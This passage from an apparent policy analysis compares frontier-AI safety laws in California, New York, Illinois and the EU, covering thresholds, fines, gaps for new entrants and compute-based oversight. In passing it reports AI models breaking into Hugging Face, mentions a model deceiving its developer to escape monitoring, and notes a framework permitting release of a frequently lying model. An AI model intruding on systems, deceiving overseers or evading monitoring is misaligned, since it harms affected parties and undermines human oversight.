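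| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In the three states, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The basic transparency report covers facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, so a small developer could comply with that requirement without mentioning any dangers. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as going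 significantly further than the other two states.

The EU requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or expecting to pass it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that a company may have to give this notice while still planning the training run, because it must reserve chips in advance. But the EU's duties apply only to models that a company puts on the European market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A newcomer that kept its best model for its own research could avoid them.

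Lawmakers wrote these rules for a small group of rich companies. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models. Both recognized that this might change. California's legislators added that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need further legislation.

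### Who signed the EU's code of practice

Developers can show they comply with the EU's rules by signing a voluntary code with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the companies that signed all three chapters.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It announced the decision on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), when Grok 4 had been out for three weeks without a model card. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. They still have to obey the law, but they must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

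Signing the code is weak evidence of good safety practices. Mistral signed the whole code and a year later got the lowest grade in the AI Safety Index, while Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth.

### A two-year-old company with a huge training run

A hypothetical company is founded in California in January 2025. In January 2027 it starts a training run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations on 300,000 rented chips, and on 1 June it releases the model in the United States and Europe. Its revenue is $20 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027.

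| Date | Event | New duties |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The company reserves chips for the run | EU: notify the Commission within two weeks |
| January 2027 | Training starts | California: report critical incidents and protect safety staff who raise concerns |
| June 2027 | The company releases the model | Three states: basic transparency report. EU: full systemic-risk duties |
| January 2028 | Its 2027 revenue makes it "large" | Three states: safety framework, risk summaries and possible fines |
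| 31 March 2028 | 90 days have passed since it became "large" | Illinois: annual independent audits |

The audit date follows the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed.

The company therefore has a model on the market for seven months before any state can require a safety framework from it. If a careful leader began a six-month pause on the day of the release, that pause would end before any state could act. If the company had earned only $400 million in 2027, it would have avoided the main state duties for at least another year.

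Until it counts as large, the company also faces no state fines, even for breaking the rules that do apply to it. Its safety staff could sue in California if it punished them for raising a warning. The EU could fine it up to €15 million, because the cap is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, and 3% of its 2026 turnover would be $600,000.

These fines are small compared with the cost of the project. At $2 per chip-hour, the company's 300,000 chips cost $600,000 an hour, so the largest state fine equals about five hours' rent and €15 million a little more than a day's. New York and Illinois will also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's power to restrict access to a model.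 That power is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines for a company that wants European customers.

### If the company has a wealthy parent

The state laws count a parent company's revenue, so if Microsoft owned the invented company, it would be a large frontier developer on the day it started training. Amazon and Microsoft, the most likely entrants in 2027, would therefore have no gap to exploit, although Illinois would not require a framework or an audit before January 2028. If these laws had existed in 2023, xAI would probably have qualified from the start through Musk's other companies.

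Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* warns that a developer's affiliates could include its major investors. But the definition of an affiliate depends on control, so a start-up that raised $10 billion from many minority shareholders would probably still count as small.

A government's income might not count in deciding whether a start-up it controls is large under the New York and Illinois laws. Both define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. Read literally, that excludes governments, though a court might disagree.

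In the EU, a parent's wealth doesn't affect which duties apply. It could raise the maximum fine if the Commission included the parent's turnover.

New York's original RAISE Act would have covered the hypothetical company without a parent. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, according to JD Supra. The hypothetical run would cost about $1.3 billion at $2 per chip-hour. The act also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, so it could have reached some followers with little compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators then adopted California's revenue test and cut the largest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

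### Publishing a policy and meeting a standard

The three states' laws require a company to publish a safety policy, but they don't set a level of safety that its models must reach. A large developer in California chooses its own danger thresholds, tests and safeguards. It can be fined only if it fails to publish or follow them, or misleads the public about them. It can change its policy at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

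Under SB 53, a weak framework is easier to obey than a strong one. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed it to release a model that lied just under half the time on an honesty test, and a company could keep that rule and still comply fully with SB 53. A leading developer could also write a clause into its framework that relaxes its safeguards when a careless rival catches up, and then invoke it without breaking the law.

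Illinois's audits only partly solve this problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls them a move from transparency to verification. The auditor will check whether the company followed its framework and whether its internal controls work, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. For example, an auditor could find that xAI had broken its honesty rule, but the audit would not force xAI to write a better one.

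The original RAISE Act contained a safety standard. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended act has no such ban. Of the laws now in force, the EU's comes closest to setting a standard, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission order them to do more. However, it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

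There is a reasonable case for starting with the publication of safety frameworks, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for loss of control, and a standard that legislators fixed in 2025 might already be out of date. Published frameworks also let critics find bad rules, as ailabwatch did with xAI's. But publication changes a company's behaviour only if customers, staff or investors care about what they read. A newcomer with few customers and one determined owner has less to fear from these groups than a company like Anthropic does, so a standard would matter most for that kind of developer.

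### Can regulators keep up?

A government that waited for a dangerous newcomer before drafting a law would probably be too late:

| Process | Months |
|---|---|
| California: from the bill's introduction to the law taking effect | 12 |
| Illinois: from signature to the first audits | 18 |
| New York: from the legislature's first vote to the law taking effect | 18–19 |
| EU: from the AI Act entering into force to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 24 |
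| Meta: from setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs to releasing Muse Spark | 9 |
| Hypothetical entrant that rents its chips: from start to release | 12 |
| xAI: from its founding to Grok 4 | 24 |

A regulator with existing powers can act much faster. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Checking the answers will take longer. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, about one for each company that received a request, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

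Regulators also rely on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) relays a complaint from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The states' reporting rules might not have helped, because they cover loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury.

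The thresholds will need frequent revision. The Commission can change its own without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, which might let it close some gaps sooner.

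Federal politics could strengthen or weaken the state laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that New York acted despite a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Mills reports that two senators proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in September, with the power to seek up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost more than $90 million, a significant expense even for a well-funded start-up.

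### Controls on computing hardware

Regulators can also find an entrant through its compute, because chips are harder to hide than plans. The table gives the hardware needed for a three-month training run, assuming each H100 runs at a quarter of its peak speed and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

| Training run (FLOP) | Example | H100s needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
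| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek's R1 | 2,000 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 5,000 | 7 |
| 10²⁶ | State threshold | 50,000 | 70 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | The invented company | 300,000 | 420 |

A 420-megawatt site needs permits, a large power supply and cooling equipment. Ontiveros and colleagues counted the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 in August 2025, more than ten months before SpaceX released Grok 4.5. Few legal duties would give that much warning. But photographs don't show who is using a site's chips. For example, SpaceX rents much of its Memphis campus to Anthropic, and G42 built its site for OpenAI.

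President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and single-site clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, the original size of xAI's Colossus. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but the rule would not have covered an American start-up.

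A reporting rule that covered all customers would reach the fastest kind of entrant, which rents its chips instead of building a data centre. Such a company would want one large site for its final training run, which would make it easier to notice, because very few customers rent 50,000 chips at once. The provider would still have to find out whether the customer was using the chips to train a frontier model.

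The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers have had far less hardware than American ones. The restrictions did not stop Moonshot from coming within five months of the frontier. If a rule covers only shipments, a Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country. Export rules do not restrict a careless newcomer in the United States, where Meta and xAI bought their chips legally from American suppliers.

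Regulators have much less power over a company whose hardware and staff are abroad. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, and so to practically every major developer in the world. But an attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. If the company had published its model's weights, no regulator could recall the copies.

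### Followers that need little compute

The biggest weakness of any system that relies on counting chips is that followers can train capable models with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with five times as much compute as the state threshold, while Moonshot's equally capable Kimi K2 Thinking used less than half the EU threshold. Thousands of organisations could rent or buy the 2,000 chips needed for a run the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's, and the site would use no more power than a large office building.

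Even OpenAI's GPT-5 may have fallen below the state threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that the model's final training run used roughly 7 × 10²⁵. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had used more than 10²⁶ on any other model.

The problem grows as training methods improve. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 will take 10²⁵ a year later and 10²⁴ the year after that. A company could then build it without crossing any of the thresholds, unless governments lowered them. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the EU threshold.

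A company that modifies an existing model takes on the EU's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A newcomer could therefore avoid those duties by downloading a strong open-weight model and adding a moderate amount of reinforcement learning.

### Would high costs keep the field small enough to govern?

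Some of the gaps would matter less if the rising cost of the frontier left very few companies able to compete. Matching OpenAI's or Anthropic's expected capacity at the end of 2026 would cost more than $200 billion. A regulator that oversees ten companies can identify each one, place inspectors inside them and notice when one starts a large training run. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Agreements are also easier to negotiate and check among ten companies than among a hundred.

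However, high costs don't keep out a careless company that has enough money. SpaceX could afford one of the largest AI sites in the world while reviewers were giving xAI an F. A small field also gives each company more bargaining power, because a government that depends on three or four suppliers may hesitate to shut one out.

Few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier, but far more could afford to follow eight months behind, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, high costs at the frontier only delay cheaper models with the same capability. A regulator that watches ten companies in 2027 may therefore need to watch many more a year or two later.

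The argument for a small field is stronger for dangers that come only from the strongest models. The EU's 36 evaluators could plausibly examine every model less than six months behind the frontier. They would need access before release, a standard to test against and the power to delay a model that failed. The EU has some of these powers, while the three American states have chosen to rely mainly on what companies publish.
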